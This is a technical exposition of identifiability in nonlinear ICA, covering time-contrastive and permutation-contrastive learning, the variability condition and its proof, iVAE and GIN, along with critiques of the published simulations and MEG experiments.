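One can locate the curve where s_1 = 0 without knowing the mixing function, because the recovered square reaches its minimum there. Any continuous path on which s_1 changes sign has to cross this curve, so one can give the recovered square a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. Nothing indicates which side should get the plus, so the result is either s_1·|s_1| or its negative. Either one is an elementwise invertible transformation of s_1.

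For more sources the curve becomes a surface, and the corollary's formula is c·sign(s_i)·q(s_i), where c is 1 or −1 and q has been shifted so that its maximum is zero. Hyvärinen and Morioka concede that this procedure "may be very difficult to implement in practice". They don't say why, but one likely reason is that a square is almost flat near zero, so small errors in its value can move the estimated surface far. Another is that each surface has many dimensions, 19 if there are 20 sources.

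Hyvärinen and Morioka claim "full" identifiability for Gaussian sources with changing variances, while the 2023 review by Hyvärinen and colleagues says that the simplest models of this type yield only the squares of the sources. These statements seem to conflict, but both can hold because the data determine more than the algorithm returns. Full identifiability assumes unlimited data and an ideal procedure for finding the surfaces, whereas the review describes what a user of time-contrastive learning can expect to get.

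### The simulation

Hyvärinen and Morioka tested the method on 20 artificial Laplacian sources. Each segment had 512 data points, and each source's standard deviation within a segment was a random number between 0 and 1. Neural networks with one to five layers mixed the sources. All layers had the same number of units and the activation functions were invertible, which made the networks invertible. One layer mixes linearly, and more layers make the mixing more nonlinear.

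The comparison included a linear ICA method that also relies on changing variances, a kernel-based method for nonlinear mixtures, and a denoising autoencoder, a neural network that learns features by cleaning up corrupted inputs. Hyvärinen and Morioka scored the methods by the mean correlation between their outputs and the true q(s_i), here the absolute values of the sources. To keep the comparison fair, they also took absolute values of the other methods' outputs. The simulation therefore didn't test whether any of the methods could recover the signs.

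The linear method did very well on linear mixtures. On nonlinear ones, only time-contrastive learning recovered the sources reasonably well. It did better with more segments and worse with more mixing layers. The number of segments ranged from 8 to 512. The theorem requires at least 21 segments for 20 sources, so the runs with the fewest segments could not have met its conditions.

A NIPS 2016 reviewer of the paper asked whether accuracy at identifying segments is related to the quality of recovery. In this simulation, as the number of segments grew, accuracy fell because some segments inevitably had similar distributions, but the correlation with the true sources rose. Low accuracy alone is therefore not a sign that recovery failed.

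The test favoured the method in three ways. The method received the true segment boundaries, its network had as many layers as the mixing network, and its output units computed absolute values because the sources were Laplacian. An analyst of real data would have to guess all three. The result shows that the theory can work with finite data when its assumptions hold. In their review of algorithms, Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the proof assumes training succeeds, but real networks can get stuck in a local optimum.

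### The brain recordings

The second test used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records brain activity with sensors outside the head. Nine volunteers had taken part in resting sessions and in sessions with blocks of sounds, images and touches, separated by rest. The recordings had 306 channels, filtered around the alpha frequency band. Hyvärinen and Morioka cut the resting data into segments of 12.5 seconds and trained networks to extract ten features. (The theory allows fewer features than channels if the remaining sources have the same distribution in every segment.)

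They then applied the trained networks to the other sessions, averaged each feature over each block, and trained a linear classifier to tell whether the volunteer was hearing, seeing or feeling something, or resting. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Features from time-contrastive learning gave consistently higher accuracy than those from the other methods, and networks with three or four layers did better than a linear one.

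Nobody knows the true sources in a brain, so this test measures how useful the features are, not whether they match the sources. It also can't show whether the final step, linear ICA, separated anything. Hyvärinen and Morioka observe that this step only rotates features that are already uncorrelated and have unit variance, and that a linear classifier can compensate for any rotation. The classifier would therefore have scored the same on ten thoroughly mixed features as on ten separated ones.

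Some of the conclusions also depend on the scale of the features. Suppose a feature takes the values 1 and 3 in one block and 2 and 2 in another. Both averages are 2, so a classifier given only averages can't distinguish the blocks. If we square the feature, the averages become 5 and 4, and the classifier can distinguish them. An elementwise invertible transformation keeps all the information in a feature but can change the accuracy of this kind of test. The other methods did much worse with plain averages here, so Hyvärinen and Morioka gave them the logarithm of each feature's power instead.

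The ranking of the methods and the advantage of deeper networks could therefore change with another choice of scale. Hyvärinen and Morioka also drew maps of brain activity by averaging the sensor signals with the features as weights. These maps could change too, since squaring a feature gives more weight to its strongest moments. Above-chance accuracy depends less on the choice of scale. If block averages on any one scale help to predict the stimulus, the features contain information about it, and no invertible change of scale can remove that information.

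The maps resembled known resting-state networks, and none of the hidden units seemed to represent artefacts (signals from outside the brain). But Hyvärinen and Morioka had used a separate output layer for each person and session, because a shared layer mainly learned technical differences between recordings. A classifier can use these differences to identify segments without finding the sources of interest. A NIPS reviewer objected that the separate layers, rather than the learning principle, seemed to have eliminated the artefacts.

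Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a later method that applies a variant of time-contrastive learning to the unpredictable part of each time series. Features it learned from unlabelled MEG data from 652 people made it substantially easier to detect whether 24 other participants were meditating. They worked better than both linear features and a classifier trained only on the labelled data. This is stronger evidence that such features are useful, but it is still not evidence that they match individual sources.

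### What later theorems changed

Time-contrastive learning was the first method to combine a general theorem for nonlinear mixtures with a practical algorithm. Hyvärinen and colleagues say that an earlier proof, by Sprekeler and others in 2014, was probably the first to show identifiability for general nonlinear mixing. That proof required every source to have a different autocorrelation function (the correlations between its present and past values), which is often unrealistic.

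The 2019 theorem of Hyvärinen and colleagues allows any suitable auxiliary variable in place of the segment number and drops the requirement of an exponential family. Under its variability condition, the recovered sources are neither linearly mixed nor squared, although the proof requires h to be invertible. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) replaced the classification task with approximate maximum likelihood, which fits a model of the data directly.

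*Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (Hälvä and Hyvärinen, 2020) also removed the need to choose segments in advance. The method assumes that the sources switch between a limited number of hidden states, which it learns together with the unmixing function. In a test on five Gaussian sources with 11 recurring states over 100,000 time steps, it recovered the sources better than time-contrastive learning at every depth of mixing, even though the older method used the best of five segment lengths. The data came from the paper's own model, so the test shows the benefit of knowing that states recur more than it shows that the method is better in general. The Gaussian sources change in mean as well as variance, and for this case the paper proves that the sources themselves, not just their squares, can be recovered up to a linear transformation.

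## Auxiliary variables and the proof that the sources separate

Time-contrastive learning gives its network one output per segment, so its auxiliary variable can take only a limited number of values. This excludes continuous quantities such as the previous observation, which almost never repeat. In their 2019 paper, Hyvärinen and colleagues replaced the task of identifying the segment with that of deciding whether a given u belongs to a given x, which works for any u. They proved that a network that does this as well as possible separates the sources if the variability condition holds.

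### A classifier for true and shuffled pairs

The sources are independent given u, so their log-density is a sum with one term per source:

log p(s | u) = q_1(s_1, u) + ... + q_n(s_n, u)

The sources need not be independent over the whole data set. For example, if a film's fight scenes tend to be loud and bright and its night scenes quiet and dark, loudness and brightness rise and fall together across the film, but they can still be independent within each kind of scene.

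The method has four steps:

1. Pair every observation x with its own value of u.
2. Make a second data set by shuffling the values of u among the observations.
3. Train a neural network to estimate the probability that a pair comes from the first set.
4. Keep the features h_1(x), ..., h_n(x) that the network computes from x as the recovered coordinates.

The network's log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of a true pair divided by that of a shuffled pair) must have the form

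r(x, u) = ψ_1(h_1(x), u) + ... + ψ_n(h_n(x), u)

The network learns both the features h_i and the functions ψ_i. Each ψ_i combines a single feature with u, so two features can't interact.

True pairs have the density p(x, u) and shuffled pairs have p(x)·p(u). With equally many of each, unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training therefore leads to

r(x, u) = log p(x | u) − log p(x)

In the earlier example with two segments, the density at loudness 2 was 0.135 in the first and 0.184 in the second. If the segments are equally long, the density over the whole recording is the average, 0.160. If we pair a clip of loudness 2 with the second segment, the ideal probability of a true pair is 0.184/(0.184 + 0.160), or 0.54. If we pair it with the first, the probability is 0.46. Both are close to 0.5, but this matters little, as with time-contrastive learning.

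The Jacobian determinant of the unmixing function appears in both log-densities of x and cancels, as it did for time-contrastive learning. In terms of the sources, the ideal log-odds are

r(x, u) = q_1(s_1, u) + ... + q_n(s_n, u) − log p(s)

The method has a small gap. If the sources are dependent over the whole data set, log p(s) is not a sum of one term per source, so no choice of h_i and ψ_i can make r equal the ideal log-odds. Adding a term a(x) to r fixes this. Hyvärinen and colleagues include such a term only in a separate theorem for exponential families, but the proof here would still hold with it, because everything that doesn't involve u cancels.

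### Choosing the auxiliary variable

If a recording's statistics drift over time, the auxiliary variable u can be time itself, so the theory no longer requires cutting the recording into segments. Hyvärinen and colleagues still found segments very useful computationally in their simulations. For images, u can be the position of a patch or the accompanying sound. In a brain experiment, it can describe the stimulus.

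The auxiliary variable can also be a class label. ICA can still be useful when labels are available, because scientists often want to understand the structure of their data more than they want to predict the label. If the labels are experimental treatments, for instance, the experimenter already knows which treatment each subject received.

As an earlier example showed, u can't be a function of x. A perfect relationship between x and u also leaves the classifier's features with no useful information. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, which uses a second view of the same sources in place of u, points out that the log ratio is then infinite wherever true pairs occur, so the classifier can recognise every true pair. A good auxiliary variable therefore affects the sources without determining them.

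### The past as auxiliary variable

A stationary time series has the same distribution at every moment, so time-contrastive learning has no changes in distribution to learn from. *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (Hyvarinen and Morioka, 2017) introduced permutation-contrastive learning for stationary series whose values depend on earlier ones. The method trains a network to distinguish pairs of consecutive data points, (x(t), x(t − 1)), from pairs whose second point is chosen at random, (x(t), x(t*)).

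This is the general method with u = x(t − 1). If each source depends only on its own past, the sources at time t are independent given their previous values. Since f is invertible, conditioning on x(t − 1) is the same as conditioning on those values.

The conditions in the 2017 paper concern the joint density p(a, b) of a source's values at two consecutive times. Define

c(a, b) = ∂² log p(a, b) / ∂a ∂b

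If consecutive values are independent, log p(a, b) is a function of a plus a function of b, so c is zero. The theorem requires c to be non-zero everywhere, a property called uniform dependence. It also requires that no source be "quasi-Gaussian". A source is quasi-Gaussian if c(a, b) equals α(a)·α(b) or its negative for some function α.

For a Gaussian source with unit variance and a correlation ρ between consecutive values, c = ρ/(1 − ρ²) everywhere, which is about 0.67 when ρ = 0.5. A constant is a product of the kind the theorem rules out, so the theorem doesn't cover Gaussian sources, however strongly they depend on their past.

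Now suppose that each new value is half the previous one plus noise with density proportional to 1/cosh(z), which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Then

c(a, b) = 0.5 / cosh²(a − b/2)

This is positive everywhere, so uniform dependence holds. If c were ±α(a)·α(b), then c(0, 0)·c(1, 1) would equal c(0, 1)·c(1, 0). The two products are 0.197 and 0.083, so this source is not quasi-Gaussian.

*Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) shows that the original proof contains an error. The published condition excludes only sources for which c factorises everywhere, but the proof also fails for a source whose c factorises on a strip, such as 0 < a < 1. Forbidding factorisation on any open region, however small, fixes the proof. The heavy-tailed source meets this stricter condition because its c does not factorise on any such region. *Disentangling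 Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) uses a similar local condition and also recovers the sources up to a permutation and a one-to-one change of each coordinate.

### The variability condition

To state the variability condition exactly, Hyvärinen and colleagues collect the slope and the curvature of every source's log-density in one vector of length 2n:

w(s, u) = (q_1′, ..., q_n′, q_1″, ..., q_n″)

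Here q_i′ and q_i″ are the first and second derivatives of q_i(s_i, u) with respect to s_i. The condition is that for every point s there exist 2n + 1 values u_0, ..., u_2n for which the 2n vectors

w(s, u_1) − w(s, u_0), ..., w(s, u_2n) − w(s, u_0)

are linearly independent. In words, the changes in slope and curvature that u produces must not be confined to fewer than 2n directions.

For two sources, the proof needs five values of u, which give four difference vectors with four entries each. The table shows an example with Gaussian sources. The log-density of a Gaussian with mean m and variance v has slope −(s − m)/v and curvature −1/v.

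| Segment | Mean and variance of s_1 | Mean and variance of s_2 | Difference from segment 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 0, 1/2 | 0, 1 | (−s_1, 0, −1, 0) |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 1/2 | (0, −s_2, 0, −1) |

For any values of s_1 and s_2, no vector in the last column is a weighted sum of the others, so the condition holds. This contradicts a remark by Hyvärinen and colleagues that Gaussian sources with changing mean and variance are too simple for the theorem. They reason that one of the two statistics, s, has no curvature, but the curvature of the other, s², is enough.

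The condition requires only linear independence, so shifting the means by 0.001 instead of 1 would also satisfy it, although detecting the smaller shift would take far more data.

The number of auxiliary-variable values the proof requires grows linearly with the number of sources, to 21 for ten sources and 201 for a hundred. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) contrasts this with a related problem, where two sufficiently different environments with Gaussian noise are enough to find which variables directly influence which others, however many variables there are. The causal graph depends only on which entries of a Jacobian are non-zero at a single point, whereas ICA has to recover the sources at every point.

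### The proof, step by step

The proof compares the recovered coordinates y = h(x) with the true sources. Since h is invertible by assumption, we can write the sources as a function of the coordinates, s = v(y), where v undoes h and then f. The goal is to show that each v_i depends on only one coordinate of y.

Start with the two expressions for the log-odds. The network computes one and the model implies the other:

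Σ_i ψ_i(y_i, u) = Σ_i q_i(v_i(y), u) − log p(v(y))

Here log p(v(y)) is the log-density of the sources over the whole data set. Now differentiate both sides with respect to two different coordinates, y_j and y_k. Every term on the left contains only one coordinate, so the left side vanishes. By the chain rule, the right side gives

0 = Σ_i [q_i″·A_i + q_i′·B_i] − C

with

A_i = (∂v_i/∂y_j)·(∂v_i/∂y_k)
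B_i = ∂²v_i / ∂y_j ∂y_k

and C the same second derivative of log p(v(y)). Only the slopes q_i′ and curvatures q_i″ depend on u. If we write this equation for u_1 and subtract the one for u_0, C disappears. Doing the same for u_2, ..., u_2n gives 2n linear equations in the 2n unknowns A_i and B_i. Their coefficients are the difference vectors of the variability condition. These are linearly independent, so every A_i and B_i must be zero.

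With the five segments in the table, the equations are simple enough to solve by inspection:

- Segment 1 gives B_1 = 0.
- Segment 2 gives −s_1·B_1 − A_1 = 0, and therefore A_1 = 0.
- Segment 3 gives B_2 = 0.
- Segment 4 gives −s_2·B_2 − A_2 = 0, and therefore A_2 = 0.

If the coordinates were instead the sources rotated by 45 degrees, A_1 would be 1/2 or −1/2, and the equation for segment 2 would not hold.

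When A_i is zero, at least one of its two factors is zero. This holds for every pair of coordinates, so at most one entry in row i of the Jacobian of v can be non-zero. The Jacobian is invertible, so no row is all zeros, and each row has exactly one non-zero entry. No two rows can have their non-zero entries in the same column, since the matrix would then be singular. The non-zero entries stay in the same positions everywhere, by the continuity argument given earlier. Each source is therefore an invertible function of one coordinate, and different sources correspond to different coordinates.

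### Where order and scale escape

The film clips show what these equations leave open. There the coordinates were y_1 = −ln(brightness) and y_2 = loudness³. For a clip with loudness 2 and brightness 4, the Jacobian of v is

| | With respect to y_1 | With respect to y_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness | 0 | 0.083 |
| Brightness | −4 | 0 |

The condition A_i = 0 requires only that the product of the two entries in each row be zero. It does not determine which entry is zero, so the order of the sources remains free. The value of the other entry is also free. It can be negative, which reverses the source, and it can change from point to point, which stretches some parts of the source's scale more than others.

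Differentiating twice with respect to the same coordinate does not constrain the features any further. The left side is then the second derivative of ψ_j instead of zero, and because ψ_j is itself learned, the equation only determines what ψ_j has to be. For example, replacing a feature by its cube root leaves the log-odds unchanged if ψ_j is changed to cube its input first.

Hyvärinen and colleagues mention the elementwise transformations in their theorem but leave the permutation implicit. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* has nearly the same proof but includes the permutation π explicitly, so that coordinate π(i) is an invertible function of source i.

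Setlur, Poczos and Black (2020), in *Nonlinear ISA with Auxiliary Variables for Learning Speech Representations*, extend the argument to sources that are vectors, such as the characteristics of a speaker. With n sources of d dimensions each, their theorem requires 2nd + 1 values of u, or 101 for five sources of ten dimensions. It guarantees recovery of each source up to an invertible function of the whole vector. Such a function can mix the vector's entries, so separating the speaker from the words could still leave the speaker's traits mixed together.

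### Sources with a single changing statistic

The variability condition fails if we remove the mean shifts from the table and let only the variances change. Every difference vector then has the form (−a·s_1, −b·s_2, −a, −b), where a and b are the changes in 1/variance for the two sources. However many segments there are, at most two such vectors can be linearly independent at a given point, and the condition requires four.

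Hyvärinen and colleagues call a source conditionally exponential of order k if

p(s_i | u) = [Q_i(s_i)/Z_i(u)] · exp(λ_i1(u)·q_i1(s_i) + ... + λ_ik(u)·q_ik(s_i))

The functions q_i1, ..., q_ik are the sufficient statistics, and u changes the shape of the density only through their multipliers. With order one, each source contributes a single direction to the difference vectors, which gives n directions in total, too few for the condition to hold. With order two or more, the condition holds almost surely if the multipliers vary independently and the statistics differ enough in slope and curvature.

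A separate theorem covers conditionally exponential sources. It requires nk + 1 values of u whose multipliers differ in linearly independent ways, and shows that the sufficient statistics can then be recovered up to an unknown linear mixture, as in time-contrastive learning.

In some cases the data do not determine this mixture. Suppose two Gaussian sources always have variance 1 and only their means change with u. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new Gaussians with variance 1 that are also independent for every u, so they satisfy the model as well as the originals do. Linear ICA can undo the rotation only if the sources are also independent and non-Gaussian over the whole data set, for example because the mean of each jumps between two distant values.

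In other cases the data contain more information than the theorem uses. When only the variances change, the rotated sources are dependent in any segment where the two variances differ, as in the earlier example where their covariance was 1.5. Separation may therefore still be possible when the variability condition fails, even though this proof no longer applies.

When u is the past of a Gaussian time series, the source has order one, because the past affects only its expected value. If two such series have the same correlations over time, any rotation of them fits equally well. Hyvarinen and Morioka accordingly prove that their method recovers only the nonlinear part of the mixing for Gaussian sources.

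If the correlations differ, comparing several time lags can separate the series completely. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* gives a criterion based on the quantity c from permutation-contrastive learning. For example, two Gaussian processes might have correlations of 0.5 and 0.8 over one second that decay exponentially to 0.25 and 0.64 over two seconds.

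| Correlation over one second | c at one second | c at two seconds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 2.22 | 1.08 | 0.49 |

The ratios differ, which is enough under the theorem to recover both sources up to order and a monotonic change of scale. If the two processes had the same correlations, the ratios would be equal for every choice of lags.

### What the simulations tested

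Hyvärinen and colleagues ran two simulations, both with three-layer random networks as mixing functions. They wanted to confirm that the framework includes something similar to time-contrastive learning, not to show that the framework works better.

In the first experiment, they placed 65,536 data points on a two-dimensional grid and used each point's position as u. Each of the five sources was Laplacian noise multiplied by a scale that varied across the grid, with random blobs of higher variance. After training, they applied linear ICA to the features, found the best possible match between features and sources, reversed signs where necessary, and computed the Pearson correlation. Like the MCC, this score therefore can't show whether the method recovered the order or sign of the sources. The results were similar to those of time-contrastive learning with 16, 64 or 256 segments.

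Hyvärinen and colleagues present this simulation as a test of the general theorem, with sources that are not conditionally exponential. But if a source is Laplacian and its scale depends only on its position, u changes its log-density only through the multiplier of |s|. By their definition, such a source is conditionally exponential of order one, so the variability condition can't hold. The test therefore seems to show that the method works in practice when the theorem's conditions aren't met, and it provides little evidence about sources that meet them.

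The second simulation used time series divided into 10, 50, 100 or 300 segments, with a random variance for each source in each segment and the segment number as u. Five sources of order one need only six values of u, so even ten segments could satisfy the theorem for exponential families. Here the score compared absolute values, because the signs remain unresolved. The results were again similar to those of time-contrastive learning.

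The proof requires h to be invertible, but the simulations did not enforce this. The last layer computed absolute values, which are the same for a number and its negative. Hyvärinen and colleagues report that the learned functions usually seem to be invertible anyway, and they hope that only the rigorous theory needs the constraint.

When the sources are symmetric, the classifier may not preserve their sign unless h is constrained. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* gives an example that satisfies a closely related variability condition, with a density proportional to exp(−z²s² − z⁴s⁴) for each source s and its counterpart z in the second view. The density is the same for s and −s, so a network that returns s² can reach the ideal log-odds just as well as one that returns s, and only the constraint on h excludes the squared version.

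## How the assumed source distributions set what remains

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* presents the identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE), which fits a model of the data instead of training a classifier. The user must choose a family of source distributions, and this choice determines how much of each source's scale remains open. If the chosen family is Gaussian with changing means and variances, only a multiplier and a shift remain undetermined for each source, though the data alone could not have narrowed the scale that far.

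### An autoencoder whose sources depend on u

A variational autoencoder has a decoder network that turns source values into an observation and an encoder network that estimates which source values could have produced a given observation. Training raises a lower bound on the likelihood of the data. In the ordinary version, the sources of every observation have the same standard Gaussian distribution. Rotating the sources doesn't change the fit, because the first layer of the decoder can rotate them back.

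In iVAE, the source distributions change with the auxiliary variable u. Given u, each source has an exponential-family distribution of order k, so u acts only through the multipliers of the source's k sufficient statistics. A separate network or a look-up table computes these multipliers from u. The user sets k in advance. The decoder must be injective, meaning that different source values never give the same output. There can still be more observed variables than sources, and the observations can contain noise.

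With unlimited data, maximising the lower bound gives a model in the true model's equivalence class if the encoder can represent the exact distribution of the sources given an observation. The encoder in the experiments returns independent Gaussians, which generally only approximate that distribution when the decoder is nonlinear.

### From a linear mixture to a permutation

Suppose that two iVAE models, one with sources s and one with sources t, give the same distribution of x for every u. Let q_true(s) be the list of all nk sufficient statistics of the first model and q_model(t) the corresponding list for the second. Given the nk + 1 suitable values of u that the earlier theorem for exponential families requires, the first iVAE theorem gives the same kind of linear relation:

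q_true(s) = A·q_model(t) + d

where A is an invertible matrix and d a constant vector. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that this follows from the exponential-family form alone. It needs neither independent sources nor a smooth decoder, so it can't separate the sources by itself.

Two further theorems simplify A. One shows that A is a block permutation if k is at least 2, the statistics are twice differentiable and the decoder has all its second-order cross derivatives. This means that the k statistics of each true source are linear mixtures of the k statistics of a single recovered source. The proof uses derivatives with respect to two different coordinates, as the general separation proof does.

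If k = 1, the same conclusion holds when the statistic is non-monotonic, meaning that it neither always rises nor always falls, and the decoder has continuous derivatives. The square is the simplest example. For two sources whose variances change, the first theorem gives

s_1² = a·t_1² + b·t_2² + c

Suppose that neither a nor b is zero. At t_1 = t_2 = 0, the right side has zero slope in every direction. The slope of the left side is 2·s_1 times the slope of s_1, and the slope of s_1 can't be zero in every direction if the map between the two sets of sources is smoothly invertible. So s_1 must be zero at that point, which makes c zero as well. But s_1 is then zero along a curve through the point. If a and b are both positive, this is a contradiction, because the right side is zero only at that point. If either is negative, the right side is negative somewhere, which is impossible because the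 left side is a square. So either a or b is zero, and each true source depends on one recovered source.

This settles the earlier three-segment example, in which the squares were correlated and linear ICA could not undo the mixture A. Two sources of order one need nk + 1 = 3 segments, so the iVAE theorem applies. It also preserves more of the sign. If s_1² = a·t_1² and the map is invertible, then s_1 = ±√a·t_1 with the same sign everywhere, which leaves one choice of sign per source.

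### Gaussian sources whose means alone change

The statistic s is monotonic, so the k = 1 theorem excludes Gaussian sources with fixed variance and changing means. No better proof could include them, because the rotation by 45 degrees described earlier is only one of many that fit the data equally well. If the variances are 1 and the means are m(u), the joint density is proportional to

exp(−|s|²/2 + m(u)·s)

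Here |s|² is the squared distance from the origin, and m(u)·s is the sum of the products m_i(u)·s_i. Any rotation R gives new sources t = R·s, with new means R·m(u) and a new decoder g(t) = f(R⁻¹·t). Rotation preserves lengths and sums of products, so |t|² = |s|² and (R·m(u))·t = m(u)·s. The new sources therefore have a density of the same form, and are independent Gaussians of variance 1 for every u. Since g(t) = f(s), they produce the same observations.

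Suppose the means are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) in three segments. Rotating these means by 45 degrees gives (0, 0), (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, 1.41). Both sets of means vary in two independent directions, so both models satisfy the first theorem. Adding more segments doesn't rule out the rotation, because it can be applied to their means as well.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* states this result for exponentially distributed sources as well, but the proof doesn't apply to them. Two such sources take only positive values, so their joint values fill one quadrant of the plane. After a 45-degree rotation, the range of one rotated source depends on the value of the other, so they aren't independent.

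### Learned statistics leave the scale open

Once A is a block permutation, we can match each true source with one recovered source. For a matched pair, the theorem gives

q_true(s) = A·q_model(t) + d

where A is now a k-by-k matrix. How much this restricts the scale depends on whether q_model is free. The theorems treat the statistics as part of what the model learns. In that case, take any smooth invertible distortion t = h(s) and let the model learn the statistics

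q_model(t) = q_true(h⁻¹(t))

The equation then holds for any h, with A the identity matrix and d = 0. So the theorem for learned statistics leaves the same elementwise freedom as the general theorem for auxiliary variables.

### Fixed Gaussian statistics leave a multiplier and a shift

Now suppose that the sources are Gaussian with changing means and variances, and that the model is restricted to this family. The statistics of both are then a value and its square, and there is no room for an arbitrary h. Sorrenson, Rother and Köthe (2020), in *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks (GIN)*, work out what is left by comparing polynomial degrees. For two recovered sources, the first theorem gives

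s_1 = a_1·t_1 + a_2·t_2 + b_1·t_1² + b_2·t_2² + c
s_1² = a quadratic in t_1 and t_2 with no product t_1·t_2

If we square the first line, the result must match the second.

1. The square contains b_1²·t_1⁴ and b_2²·t_2⁴. The second line has no fourth powers, so b_1 = b_2 = 0.
2. What remains of the first line is s_1 = a_1·t_1 + a_2·t_2 + c, whose square contains 2·a_1·a_2·t_1·t_2. The second line has no such product, so a_1 or a_2 is zero.
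3. They can't both be zero, because s_1 would then be constant.

So s_1 = a·t + c, where t is one of the two recovered sources. The argument both separates the sources and rules out nonlinear rescaling of them. It leaves undetermined their order, a multiplier that may be negative, and a shift. The multiplier and shift remain because the model learns the means and variances, which can change to compensate for them. Fixing the source distributions completely would determine the multiplier and shift too.

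In the film-clip example, a recovery of this kind would preserve the relative sizes of steps in loudness, so a step twice as large as another on the true scale would also be twice as large on the recovered one. But this holds only if loudness itself is Gaussian within every segment. Suppose instead that its logarithm is Gaussian, which makes loudness lognormal. One analyst fits a model with Gaussian sources, and another fits one with lognormal sources.

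| True loudness | Coordinate in a Gaussian model | Coordinate in a lognormal model | Coordinate in another lognormal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 8 | 2.83 |

In the Gaussian model, the step in loudness from 4 to 8 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. It is four times as large in the first lognormal model and twice as large in the second, which uses the square root of loudness. Each decoder can undo its own change of scale, so all three models fit the data equally well. The Gaussian model's loudness scale therefore comes from the Gaussian assumption.

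The data can still show that no Gaussian scale exists. Some change of scale makes any continuous source Gaussian within a single segment, but with several segments the same change has to work for all of them. This is impossible for a source s with a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution on the positive numbers whose statistics are ln s and s, if both of its parameters vary enough between segments. If the rescaled source t were Gaussian in every segment, ln s and s would both be polynomials in t of degree two or less. The exponential of one such polynomial would then equal another, which is possible only if both are constant. A Gaussian model therefore can't fit these data perfectly. A perfect fit is evidence that some Gaussian scale exists, but it doesn't establish that the source acts on that scale or that an interpreter has that scale in mind.

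Sorrenson and colleagues make the same comparison for other families that have two statistics. The table gives four of their results, all under the assumption that the true sources and the model belong to the same family.

| Family | Sufficient statistics | What remains for each source |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | s, s² | s = a·t + c |
| Lognormal | ln s, (ln s)² | ln s = a·ln t + c |
| Gamma | ln s, s | s = a·t |
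| Beta (values between 0 and 1) | ln s, ln(1 − s) | s = t or s = 1 − t |

For the gamma family, the scale factor a must be positive, so the direction is determined but the unit is not. The beta family determines the unit and leaves the direction open. These results can overstate how much remains undetermined, because they compare only the statistics rather than the whole densities. For the inverse Gaussian family, for example, Sorrenson and colleagues list both s = a·t and s = a/t. But the reciprocal of an inverse Gaussian variable is not inverse Gaussian, so a model restricted to that family excludes the second option.

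### The iVAE simulation

The main simulation used a four-layer network to mix five Gaussian sources. The data had 40 segments of 1,000 samples, and the variance of each source in each segment was a random number between 0.5 and 3. iVAE reached an MCC above 95%. An ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants trained to favour independent coordinates, β-VAE and β-TC-VAE, failed to recover the sources. None of these three models used the segment labels, so the comparison mainly shows the value of the auxiliary variable.

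The sources and the model were both Gaussian, so the theory predicts recovery up to order, sign, scale and shift, none of which affects the MCC. The high score confirms that iVAE works when the assumed family is correct, but it does not measure how much a wrong family would distort the scale.

iVAE also did slightly better than time-contrastive learning on data with 10 to 50 segments. The gap was much clearer in a simulation with two sources that made the segments easy to identify. One observed variable was an exact copy of the second source, whose mean differed strongly between segments. A classifier could identify the segments well from that variable alone, and time-contrastive learning achieved high accuracy without unmixing the other one. High accuracy is therefore no guarantee of recovery, just as low accuracy was no sign of failure in the earlier simulation. iVAE has to model the whole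 distribution of the observations, and it recovered both sources.

### GIN and the handwritten digits

Sorrenson and colleagues tested the Gaussian result with GIN, the General Incompressible-flow Network. GIN is an invertible neural network that preserves volume, so it can stretch some directions only by shrinking others. It has one coordinate for each observed variable, and the user doesn't need to know the number of sources. In theory, each source corresponds to one coordinate, and the distributions of the remaining coordinates don't change with u.

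In an artificial test, two sources varied between five classes, and eight other variables contained only weak noise. An invertible network mixed all ten. With 100,000 data points, GIN recovered the two sources and gave the other coordinates little weight, but with 10,000 it split one source across two coordinates. Such splits occurred when the classes overlapped too little, which left gaps that more data could fill. GIN also succeeded with three classes, although the theorem requires five for two sources with two statistics each, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

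Sorrenson and colleagues then trained GIN on 240,000 images of handwritten digits, with the digit as the auxiliary variable. They found 22 coordinates with a visible effect on the images. Eight affected all digits, including slant, line thickness and height, and 14 affected only some parts of some digits, such as the lower right stroke of a 2. With ten classes, the theorem covers at most four sources, and 22 sources would require 45 classes. The fit was also imperfect, since the model generated no sevens with crossbars, although about 5% of the sevens in the data have them. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the coordinates are the true sources, even though they are easy to interpret, and Sorrenson and colleagues note that some remain entangled.

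One approach ranks the coordinates by standard deviation and treats this as a measure of importance. Preserving volume doesn't justify the ranking, because it restricts only the product of the factors that scale the coordinates. Doubling one coordinate and halving another leaves the volume and the fit unchanged, but can reverse their order in the ranking.

### Counts and yes-or-no observations

The published version of *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* claimed that its theorems also hold for discrete observations, such as binary variables. A corrigendum withdrew this claim because the proof contained an error. The theorems require an injective map from sources to observations, and no such map exists from a continuum of source values to a list of zeros and ones. In a simulation with 100 binary variables and ten sources, iVAE still did better than an ordinary variational autoencoder,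 which the corrigendum describes as a strong sign that some identifiability result is possible.

Binary data may not determine how the probabilities behind the observations are distributed, which makes it difficult to apply the theorems to those probabilities, even though they can vary continuously. A variable that equals 1 with probability 0.5 every time produces the same data as one whose probability is 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chance. Xi and Bloem-Reddy consider identifiability highly unlikely when the sources are continuous and the observations are discrete, including counts, because the data supply too few constraints.

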